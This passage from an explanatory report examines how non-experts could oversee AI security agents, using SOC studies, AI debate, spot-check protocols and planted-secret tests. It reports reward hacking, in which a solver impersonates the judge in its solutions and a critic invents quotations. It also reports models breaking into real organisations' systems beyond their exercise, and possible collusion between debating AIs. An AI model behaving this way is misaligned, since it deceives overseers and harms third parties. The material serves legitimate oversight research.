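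The agent probably saved time. Its three heaviest users estimated savings of roughly 30–50%, and two of them closed tickets faster than their own estimates for doing the work by hand. The third analyst's times were less clear. By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." In 91 of the 108 tickets, the analysts sent the agent nothing after the opening request. This could mean that the drafts were good or that the analysts had stopped questioning them, and the records alone aren't enough to tell which.

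The analysts also accepted all 38 of the agent's verdicts that an alert was harmless.

### Three tools at a company

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at a multinational company. Two doctoral students spent six months in its security operations centre in 2025, working remotely with 18 people, including the head of security and members of neighbouring teams. They built three tools. One wrote search queries for the company's logs, another looked for devices that had stopped reporting to the security system and drafted emails to their owners, and the third turned incident records into an account of what happened and why.

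The analysts treated the AI's results as hypotheses. They asked whether they could quickly compare an answer with something they already knew, whether similar inputs produced similar answers, and whether checking took less effort than doing the job themselves. The incident tool had instructions to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing, which at least made some gaps visible.

Early versions disappointed the analysts. The query tool could not take in the details of an alert, so it used generic or invented values instead. Analysts used it more after the researchers added a space for pasting in logs and the director asked staff to contribute real queries as examples. The device tool remained partly manual because the company had not authorized the AI to fetch internal data by itself.

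The benefits Hahn and colleagues report are the analysts' own impressions. A new recruit said they started investigations with the incident tool to find an approach, and thought it could help train others. Another analyst said of a tool, "It helps with things I don't know". These two were using the AI much as the shop owner would, for work they could not yet do or judge alone. Nobody tested whether they noticed when the AI was wrong.

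### When the AI says an email is safe

An experiment can test this by planting mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) did so with a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing, which are messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company. Each classified 25 real emails as malicious or not. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and had been told how often each kind of verdict was right.

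The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono included two wrong verdicts in each participant's set. One marked a harmless email as malicious, and the other marked a malicious email as safe. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. The first group showed this automation bias even though they knew that the agent could be wrong.

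The agent biased the analysts mainly when it wrongly called an email safe. When it wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of those who saw the verdict agreed, compared with 48% of those who had no AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysts also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails when they had the agent. They seem to have looked more closely after a warning and less closely after being told an email was safe.

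Bono's rates also allow a comparison with the agent working alone. For a set of 25 emails with the two planted errors, they come to roughly:

| Correct classifications | Analysts alone | Analysts shown the verdicts | Agent alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious emails (of 5) | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Harmless emails (of 20) | 12.9 | 16.8 | 19 |
| All emails (of 25) | 17.0 | 20.9 | 23 |

The agent helped people avoid false alarms but did not help them catch more malicious emails. It did better overall without them, because they overturned more of its correct verdicts than its wrong ones.

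In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. By that second comparison, they tended to do worse on decisions, such as classifying an image, and better on tasks that involved creating something. They also did better when the person was stronger than the AI. Most of those experiments predate today's agents, but Bono's trial and the hacking contest in which an agent outscored nearly all the student teams are consistent with these findings.

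Bono concludes that people should review only the emails the agent calls malicious, which is how the product works. Analysts who worked this way found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they no longer spent time on harmless ones. However, nobody would see the malicious emails that the agent wrongly calls safe, and analysts who were shown such emails with the wrong verdict still caught 54% of them. The planted errors made the agent miss one malicious email in five, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples. A company might reasonably accept that miss rate to save time, especially if it has other defences.

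### Junior analysts and graduate students

There is little direct evidence that beginners are worse at checking an AI's findings. In Bono's trial, analysts with up to a year of experience caught 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors did. Bono attributes this to junior staff spending more of their working day on reported phishing. Recent practice at the task may therefore matter more than years in the profession.

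*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation about an alert. The participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security, classified 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only how confident the AI was and 71% when they read a short explanation in plain language. They classified 78% correctly with a counterfactual, which tells the user what would have changed the recommendation (for example, the alert would matter less if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats). They classified 82% correctly with a confidence bar and an optional explanation, which was not significantly more than with the counterfactual.

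People read the plain-language explanations fastest. Rajhans reports that novices trusted them too much, but doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the two groups. Rajhans still recommends starting junior staff on plain-language explanations and then moving them to counterfactuals. That order seems backwards for anyone whose main problem is accepting too much. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the guidelines preliminary because the study was small.

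*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a larger comparative experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it to future work.

Even these beginners had studied or worked in security. The shop owner has done neither, so studies of people who could mostly evaluate the work cannot show how well she would supervise the same agent. They may make the AI look safer than it would be if she used it, because their results include the analysts' corrections.

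The same caution applies to written summaries, which are probably the part of an investigation she would find easiest to read. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested AI summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, summaries written entirely by the AI often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the AI, the summaries took less effort to produce and were more readable and consistent. This fits the finding that people and AI combine better when they are creating something. But someone who has only the summary can't check it for missing details, as an analyst who knows the incident can.

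### Tying autonomy to trust and risk

If people check some of an AI's work better than the rest, a centre could give it more freedom on some tasks than on others. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels, modelled on the ones engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | Autonomy (*A*) | What the AI does | What people do |
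|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | Nothing | Investigate and respond by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and suggests steps | Make the decisions |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Handles routine steps and prepares a response, such as disconnecting a server | Approve or reject critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Acts by itself on defined tasks, such as deleting phishing emails | Supervise and deal with exceptions |
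| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Runs nearly everything, including recovery from an attack | Audit its decisions and set policy |

The university's agent belongs at about Level 1, since it gathers evidence and makes suggestions. Microsoft's phishing product is closer to Level 3 because it closes emails without human approval when it classifies them as safe.

The amount of autonomy comes from a formula:

*A* = 1 − (*λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

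*C* is the complexity of the task, *R* is its risk and *T* is trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The two *λ* values weight complexity and risk. Human involvement is 1 − *A*. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and a task scores 0.8 for complexity and for risk. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.6, so a person still approves critical actions. Raising trust to 0.9 increases autonomy to 0.92, which is Level 4, and removes that approval even though the task is just as dangerous. At full trust, autonomy is 1 whatever the risk, so a centre that used the formula would probably want a separate limit on autonomy for its most dangerous tasks.

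The trust score is even harder for a non-expert to use. The shop owner cannot score her agent's past performance if she doesn't know which of its findings were right. She could rate its explanations, but a clear explanation would then earn the agent more freedom even if it was wrong. Level 2 would also give her little protection, since she would be approving actions she could not judge.

The evidence for the scheme comes from exercises that Mohsin and colleagues ran themselves in a simulated port, where one team attacked the depth sensors, a conveyor belt and the trains. The defenders worked with CyberAlly, an AI assistant that gained more autonomy as they came to trust it. The researchers report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. They describe no control group, so some of these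 gains could come from practice or from differences between exercises. The results suggest that such an assistant can help a trained team, but the exercises did not test whether the formula picks the right level of autonomy.

### The UK government's 407 findings

In 2026, the UK government tried using AI to find flaws before attackers did, a job closer to the shop owner's. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations scanned their own published code with advanced models. Over a month, they made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding. That excludes the time of the staff and the specialists who helped them.

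The findings included critical weaknesses that could have let attackers get past a login, reach private data or run code on government machines. The organisations fixed all of these and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings. Some of the findings were already known, and other defences covered them. The Centre gives no count of these or of false positives, so the cost of each new and serious flaw could be far higher than £32.

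One flaw was in the automation for an important digital service whose code was public and open to proposed changes from outsiders. A safeguard restricted what proposals from unknown contributors could trigger. But a specially written comment on a proposal triggered the same automation another way, and part of the comment then ran as a command. An attacker could have used this to steal passwords and perhaps tamper with the code. Anyone can understand that strangers should not be able to run commands, but finding the flaw took a detailed reading of how the automation worked.

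One team used six AI stages (triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary), each of which challenged the previous stage's work. In one case, the AI lowered the severity of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A member of the team then checked every line, confirmed again that the weakness was exposed, and dealt with the false positives. The team presumably kept a person at the end because a chain of AI reviewers still produces a judgement, unlike the crash detectors that Anthropic used for memory errors. Another team ran conventional scanning programs first and had the AI investigate the results.

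According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, how the teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used, and the best findings still relied heavily on human expertise. Agents also produced possible findings far faster than people could validate them. If one specialist needed an hour to check each of the 407, the work would take about eleven weeks.

The Centre's answer is to choose targets carefully and have the AI discard weak findings before a person sees them. This makes the specialists' workload manageable, but no person checks what the AI discards. A team could have someone examine a random sample of the discarded findings to estimate how many were real. The shop owner could ask her agent for a similar sample, but she would have to pay someone to judge it.

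## Helping a non-expert judge with arguments

The shop owner could also ask a second AI to argue against the first. Suppose her agent reports that it has fixed the flaw that let customers open each other's orders. The second AI objects that the invoice download page still accepts any order number. She would not have thought of the invoice page herself, but she understands the objection as soon as she reads it.

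*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Two AIs receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making statements, then a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. One AI's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A debater with a false answer has to defend every part of it against an equally capable opponent, who needs to find only one weak point. The judge then has to recognise that weak point, which should take less skill than finding it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, expect debate to bring out subtle flaws that a judge would miss through lack of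 expertise, care or time. But if a skilled debater can defend an error as easily as a truth, the judge hears two persuasive arguments and still can't tell which is right.

### What debate has to beat

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. As the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, there is a 50% chance that the consultant must argue for the wrong answer, so a judge who always agrees with it is correct half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. The shop owner is in this position whenever she reads her agent's report.

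In the early experiments, judges answered questions about a short story that only the debaters had read. The debaters could show the judge genuine quotations from it, but debates of one or two turns did not significantly help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges took part in the exchange and did better with debate than with consultancy. Many mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

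Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the story, so part of the benefit probably came from debaters finding the right passage. That would help the shop owner less, because a judge can understand a quotation from a story, while the shop owner could read a genuine line of code and not know which side it supported.

Also unlike these consultants, a real agent is not made to defend a wrong answer. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, which may be right most of the time. If so, the judge can do well by always agreeing, and any method of helping her has to do better than that.

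### People who knew the AI was usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple kinds of help under these more realistic conditions. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed alone, questioned an OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time, and its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

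The model's help raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%. But the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a very short debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the model got wrong, where a user most needs help, people who had seen both arguments were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

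Participants chose the right answer in 72 of the conversations where the model's initial answer was wrong, or about 38% of them. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or used the replies to work out the answer. Looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that is wrong in a consistent way, or one that deceives competently.

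In the second study, people had more time and could use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

People with the list averaged 73% and people without it 74%. One reason may be that, according to experts, only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so ten people are too few to estimate the average precisely, but two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

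The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. This happened even among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people may have become more confident in the whole answer each time they verified one of them.

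The shop owner could easily do the same. If her agent reported that her login page was open to "session fixation", she would find plenty of articles about it and learn that the attack is real and serious, but not whether her page is open to it.

A debate does not automatically remove this bias. Ideally, the judge would have no opinion before the debate and would not know which answer the AI under evaluation prefers. But the owner would usually know which of the two AIs is the agent she has used for months, and might side with it before reading the arguments. Hiding which AI wrote which argument might help, although she could probably guess.

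### An earlier success, re-examined

These results were more discouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people talking to an AI model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that on questions testing factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than people who answered wrongly, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

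This would make sense if people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and a person knows the answers to 10 of the other 30. Together they can score 80 without the person evaluating any arguments.

The reanalysis does not rule out that cross-examination helped a little, since people may have asked more about the harder questions. It also does not explain the results from the other half of the original experiment, a reading test. Pairs of people and models did better on that test too, and the number of messages was unrelated to their accuracy.

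Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as models learn more of what people know. That seems right for medicine or law, but less so for facts about one shop. The university analysts dismissed alerts because they knew that students set up tunnels, which no model could have learned in training. The owner can contribute local knowledge like this too, but it won't help her judge a claim about how her software handles passwords.

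### Debate with 507 people

The best evidence that debate helps ordinary people comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). In this study, 507 people judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

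Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. Other participants questioned a single consultant, and some discussed the debate with other people before giving a final answer. Carro and colleagues also calculated what groups would have decided by voting.

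| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alone, with a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, with a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a simple vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Accuracy rose significantly with debate but did not improve with consultancy, although people became more confident after talking to a consultant. The two groups started at different levels of accuracy, however, which makes debate's lead look larger than it is. Their final scores differ by about nine points. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had roughly 92 people and the consultancy group 80, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

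Debate also left 42% of judgments wrong, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. That error rate is too high to rely on when approving a change to a live payment system.

Most of the improvement in the voting results seems to come from the debates. Carro and colleagues regrouped answers from people who had already judged debates, rather than running a separate voting experiment. Individually, those people were right about 61% of the time, so a simple vote added about one percentage point and a weighted vote about four. Discussion did not improve accuracy, as the people who discussed the debate had been right 63.0% of the time beforehand.

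Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident judgments are more likely to be right. Among the programmers in the gym study, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. After these debates, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. The shop owner could perhaps act on a debate only when it left her very sure, and otherwise ask the freelancer. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75%, but only 28% of judgments were that confident, so she would be asking him often.

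The statements were fairly simple facts that required no long chain of reasoning, and the researchers wrote them without expert review. Many participants also started with a false belief that a good argument could correct, whereas the owner may have no belief about whether her server's settings are safe.

### When the judge is another AI

The owner could let a third AI decide which side won the debate. Anthropic's agent produces thousands of findings, and nobody could read a debate about each one, so companies would need AI judges as well.

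Carro and colleagues had mixed results with debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably already contained most of the facts, so they had little to gain.

Panels of AI judges could converge on a wrong answer. When seven copies of the same model discussed a debate, minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the mix of models may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result supports Cloudflare's choice of a different model for its reviewing agent.

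*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when an AI judge benefits from debate, using programming problems and logic puzzles with automatically checkable answers. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with open consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

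The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was one of the judges that did not benefit. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. When it had a critic, it began to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

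A single critique was enough, since letting the two sides reply to each other did not change the results. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not work as well as a critic. The shop owner could get most of the benefit by asking one independent AI what is wrong with the agent's report, which costs little and avoids a long technical argument.

But the user might resemble gpt-oss-20B as a judge. She cannot work through the code herself, so she may just replace her trust in the agent with trust in the critic. A later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a level of ability below which a judge gains nothing from debate. Its judges were all AI models, and it is unknown where a person without training would fall.

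### Training an AI through debate

*AI safety via debate* mainly proposed using debate to train AIs. Users of the finished system would see only an answer. The hope is that defending its answers against an opponent during training will lead an AI to give more honest ones.

Other approaches to scalable oversight also concern training. *Recursive reward modelling*, which, like debate, dates from 2018, trains models to predict what people prefer, uses them to give feedback to more capable models, and repeats the process. More recently, researchers studying *weak-to-strong generalization* have tested whether a strong model can outperform the weaker model whose labels it learns from. Neither approach gives a user a way to judge a particular piece of finished work.

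A model trained with a weak judge can learn to get the judge's approval without doing the task properly, a known problem called *reward hacking*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind with a model that solved competition mathematics problems and a weaker model that judged the solutions. The researchers knew the right answers but did not show them to the judge.

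When the model had no opponent, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. About 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared in roughly 90% of its solutions.

In the debate version, a critic attacked each solution before the judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went its way, and the critic received the rest. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference:

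(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Two points is a small gain. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not decline later, because on a task without known answers, nobody can see when it starts to fall.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited each critique to 50 to 150 words. Even then, it used bold type and capital letters and rarely admitted that a solution was right, although its usual instructions told it to. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

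In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they use only the solver's first answer, so they can accept a critic that lies as long as the solver improves. They would still like better critics, since the word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. People would design the debate's rules and audit the results rather than read every answer.

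The shop owner could benefit from an agent trained this way even if she never sees a debate. But she should not take advice from the critic, because it would argue against a sound repair almost as strongly as against a bad one.

Even an honest AI critic that knows a repair is faulty may fail to persuade a user who understands less. Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the correct answers. One learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but another, which was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, improved only slowly.

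### Would this work for exploits?

Running an exploit shows whether it works, so that question needs no debate. A debate opponent would be more useful for claims that running the exploit doesn't settle, such as how serious the flaw is, whether an outsider can reach it, and whether the agent searched the whole site.

Arguments from an opposing AI would help most where the decisive evidence is in plain language. Such an AI could have answered three of the "confirmed" findings in the Mythos report by quoting curl's documentation, and a non-expert might well have understood the passages. The invented buffer overflow of 2023 would have been harder. One AI would have said that the code failed to check the length of a message, the other would have pointed to the line with the check, and the owner would have needed a test to tell which was right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* likewise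 gives the user checks to carry out, so that she does not have to choose between arguments.

Debate could also help the owner judge the steps the agent took, but only if the opponent could read the agent's complete log. The opponent might find the one line in several thousand where the agent tried a password on the hosting company's login page, which the owner would understand immediately. But an opponent rewarded for winning would also have a reason to make harmless steps sound alarming, and the owner might stop listening after a few false alarms.

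The two AIs could also fail to oppose each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate gives accurate results only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that AIs already somewhat misaligned could work together to fool the judge.

No published experiment appears to test debate with non-experts on security tasks. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes debate for code as agents criticising each other's contributions without human intervention. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), three OpenAI models judged whether other models were right about the existence, type and exploitability of vulnerabilities in code, and decided each point by majority vote. The judges did not debate and had a reference answer to compare with, and people who knew security checked their judgements.

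Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply by using findings that experts have already judged, such as the 45 that curl's maintainers sorted in November. Some people without training would read only the agent's report, and others would also read an independent critique. The main measure would be how often each group accepted a false finding, compared with someone who believed every report.

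## Small checks that a non-expert can carry out

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a method in which the user doesn't have to decide which argument to believe, as the judge of a debate does. However persuasive the AI's explanation is, the user accepts a claim only after it has passed enough small checks, each with a known chance of catching a false claim.

The method borrows from *interactive proofs*, a field of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc replace the classical theory's verifier, a program that never makes a mistake, with a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

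The main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. Before questioning the AI, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. Each session's speakers and room must be available, and overlapping sessions cannot share a speaker or a room. The organiser then picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a talk until 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the schedule fails that check whatever the AI says.

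The organiser rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If time runs out first, the organiser rejects the claim, although it may be true.

The list and the records stay fixed, so the AI cannot steer the organiser towards the parts that are in order. The organiser may also follow up anything suspicious, as long as they decide beforehand how often to make a random draw instead. Only the random draws count towards the guaranteed chance of finding a fault.

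### What the checks guarantee

The guarantees depend on three numbers:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries the check out correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest AI supplies what the check needs.

A check catches a false claim with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), so a false claim passes with probability at most

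*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. The user chooses *δ*, the risk of accepting a false claim that she can tolerate, and accepts when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*. If the three numbers are the same for every check and she needs *n* passes, then

Pr(accept, if the claim is false) ≤ *δ*

Pr(accept, if the claim is true) ≥ (*ac*)ⁿ

The first guarantee holds whatever strategy the AI uses, even if it adapts its answers to deceive her. The second holds only if the AI is honest, and it weakens as *n* grows because each extra check is another chance for someone to make a mistake.

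Suppose the shop owner has 20 rules for her site, such as "customers cannot open each other's orders" and "a password-reset link works only once". The agent says that the site obeys all of them, but it breaks one. If she picks one of the 20 at random for each check, each check has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The chance that she misses it every time is 5.1% after 58 checks and 4.8% after 59.

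If the site follows every rule but she makes a mistake on 1% of her checks, and each mistake makes a sound rule look broken, the chance that all 59 checks pass is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. Mistakes can also hide a real fault, so she needs 60 checks instead of 59.

Stronger checks make an enormous difference. If each one catches a false claim half the time, five are enough:

| Method | Checks | False claim accepted, no mistakes | False claim accepted, 1% mistakes | True claim accepted, 1% mistakes |
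|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random rule from a list of 20 | 59 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 55% |
| Check that catches half of false claims | 5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 95% |
| Each of the 20 rules once | 20 | 0% | 1% | 82% |

The percentages assume the worst kind of mistake in each column, and that a false claim breaks only one of the 20 rules.

A user can check some calculations with much less work than it takes to redo them. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, **A** and **B**, and reports the result **C**. The user can multiply a random column of zeros and ones by **B** and then by **A**, and compare the outcome with **C** times the same column. If **C** contains even one error, the two outcomes differ at least half the time. Random checks of a website don't offer the same odds, because one broken rule may show up in only one test.

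With only 20 rules, the owner would do better to check each rule once than to draw rules at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc make the same observation about a schedule with 100 requirements. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, random draws require at least 332 passed checks, whereas checking every item once would be enough if the organiser made no mistakes. Random checks are more useful when a false claim is likely to break many rules. If it broke 10 of 100, 29 random checks, all carried out correctly, would bring the risk of accepting it below 5%.

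She could also repeat a failed check before rejecting the claim. If her mistakes are independent, she will make the same one twice only once in 10,000 checks, and a true claim will pass all 60 checks more than 99% of the time. Repeating the check barely weakens her protection, because a real fault usually shows up again, but it would not help if she had misunderstood the test, since she would misunderstand it the second time too.

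### A secret planted on the test machine

A check used in hacking contests can show almost conclusively that an exploit works. Before the agent starts, the owner or her freelancer hides a random string of 20 letters and digits on a test machine, where only an administrator should be able to read it. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible strings, so the agent could not guess the right one, and returning it shows that the agent got in.

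In the protocol's terms, *q* is practically zero, and *c* is close to one because the owner only has to compare two strings. She can also choose a new secret for each run. *PACEbench* (2025), a set of hacking tests for AI, uses freshly generated secrets so that an agent cannot fake a success.

What a secret proves depends on where it is placed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) uses a random string in a database to confirm that an agent can read the database. For attacks on whole machines, it checks for markers in an ordinary folder and in one reserved for the administrator, which distinguishes limited access from full control. On the shop's test copy, a secret in a dummy customer's order would show whether the agent could read that order, but not whether it could take over the server.

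If the agent's own login can read the file, or someone leaves the secret in a shared folder, the agent proves nothing by returning the secret. A person with no training could easily make either mistake when setting up the check.

The secret also doesn't identify the flaw. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities and asked them to turn each into an exploit that ran code without permission. They treated a recovered secret as necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent could get in another way:

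| Model | Secrets recovered | Through the intended flaw |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |

In the other 159 cases, the agents mostly found a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit. The researchers used AI judges to tell the two kinds of success apart, and checked the judges against 58 cases that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. One judge matched the hand labels in all 58 cases and the other in 56. The judges therefore seem reliable, but experts had to label cases to establish that.

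An unexpected route to the secret is still a real flaw in the shop owner's site, so the check has worked. But when she pays for a repair, the freelancer might close the flaw described in the report and leave open the one the agent actually used. She can test the repair by planting a new secret and running the same exploit again. If the exploit still works, the repair has not fixed the problem, although she won't know why.

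### Why a sample cannot show that the agent did nothing else

A user cannot plant a similar secret to check that the agent kept to its task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises in which models had to recover a planted secret from a fictional company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In six runs, they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

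One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines, including one belonging to a security company. It then used that company's passwords to gain further access. Anthropic found the incidents about three months after the earliest one, by reviewing 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, help explain why spot checks don't solve the problem. They study long computations that rely on many human judgements, where a verifier wants to look at only a few. If the conclusion would stay the same even with a share *ε* of the judgements wrong, the number the verifier must look at in one of their methods grows with 1/*ε*, regardless of the total. They suggest making conclusions sturdier by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

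If a conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. "The agent did nothing else" is one such conclusion, because a single forbidden action makes it false. Suppose the agent's log has 3,000 entries and one records an attempt to enter the hosting company's system. The owner would have to read a random sample of 2,850 entries to have a 95% chance of seeing that one. She would also have to recognise it as forbidden, and even if she read the whole log, she would miss any action that wasn't recorded there.

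Asking several people would make each judgement more reliable but would not reduce the number of entries to judge. The user could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether the test machine sent anything to an address outside an approved list. She can check this if someone has set up a complete record of the machine's traffic, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

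Sometimes nobody can identify the right answer, but several people can each rule out a particular one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that an illness doesn't involve the heart without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgements.

Each question has *K* possible answers, each covered by a different specialist. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" identifies the right answer. Because the specialist is chosen at random, a "no" is equally likely to rule out any one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers.

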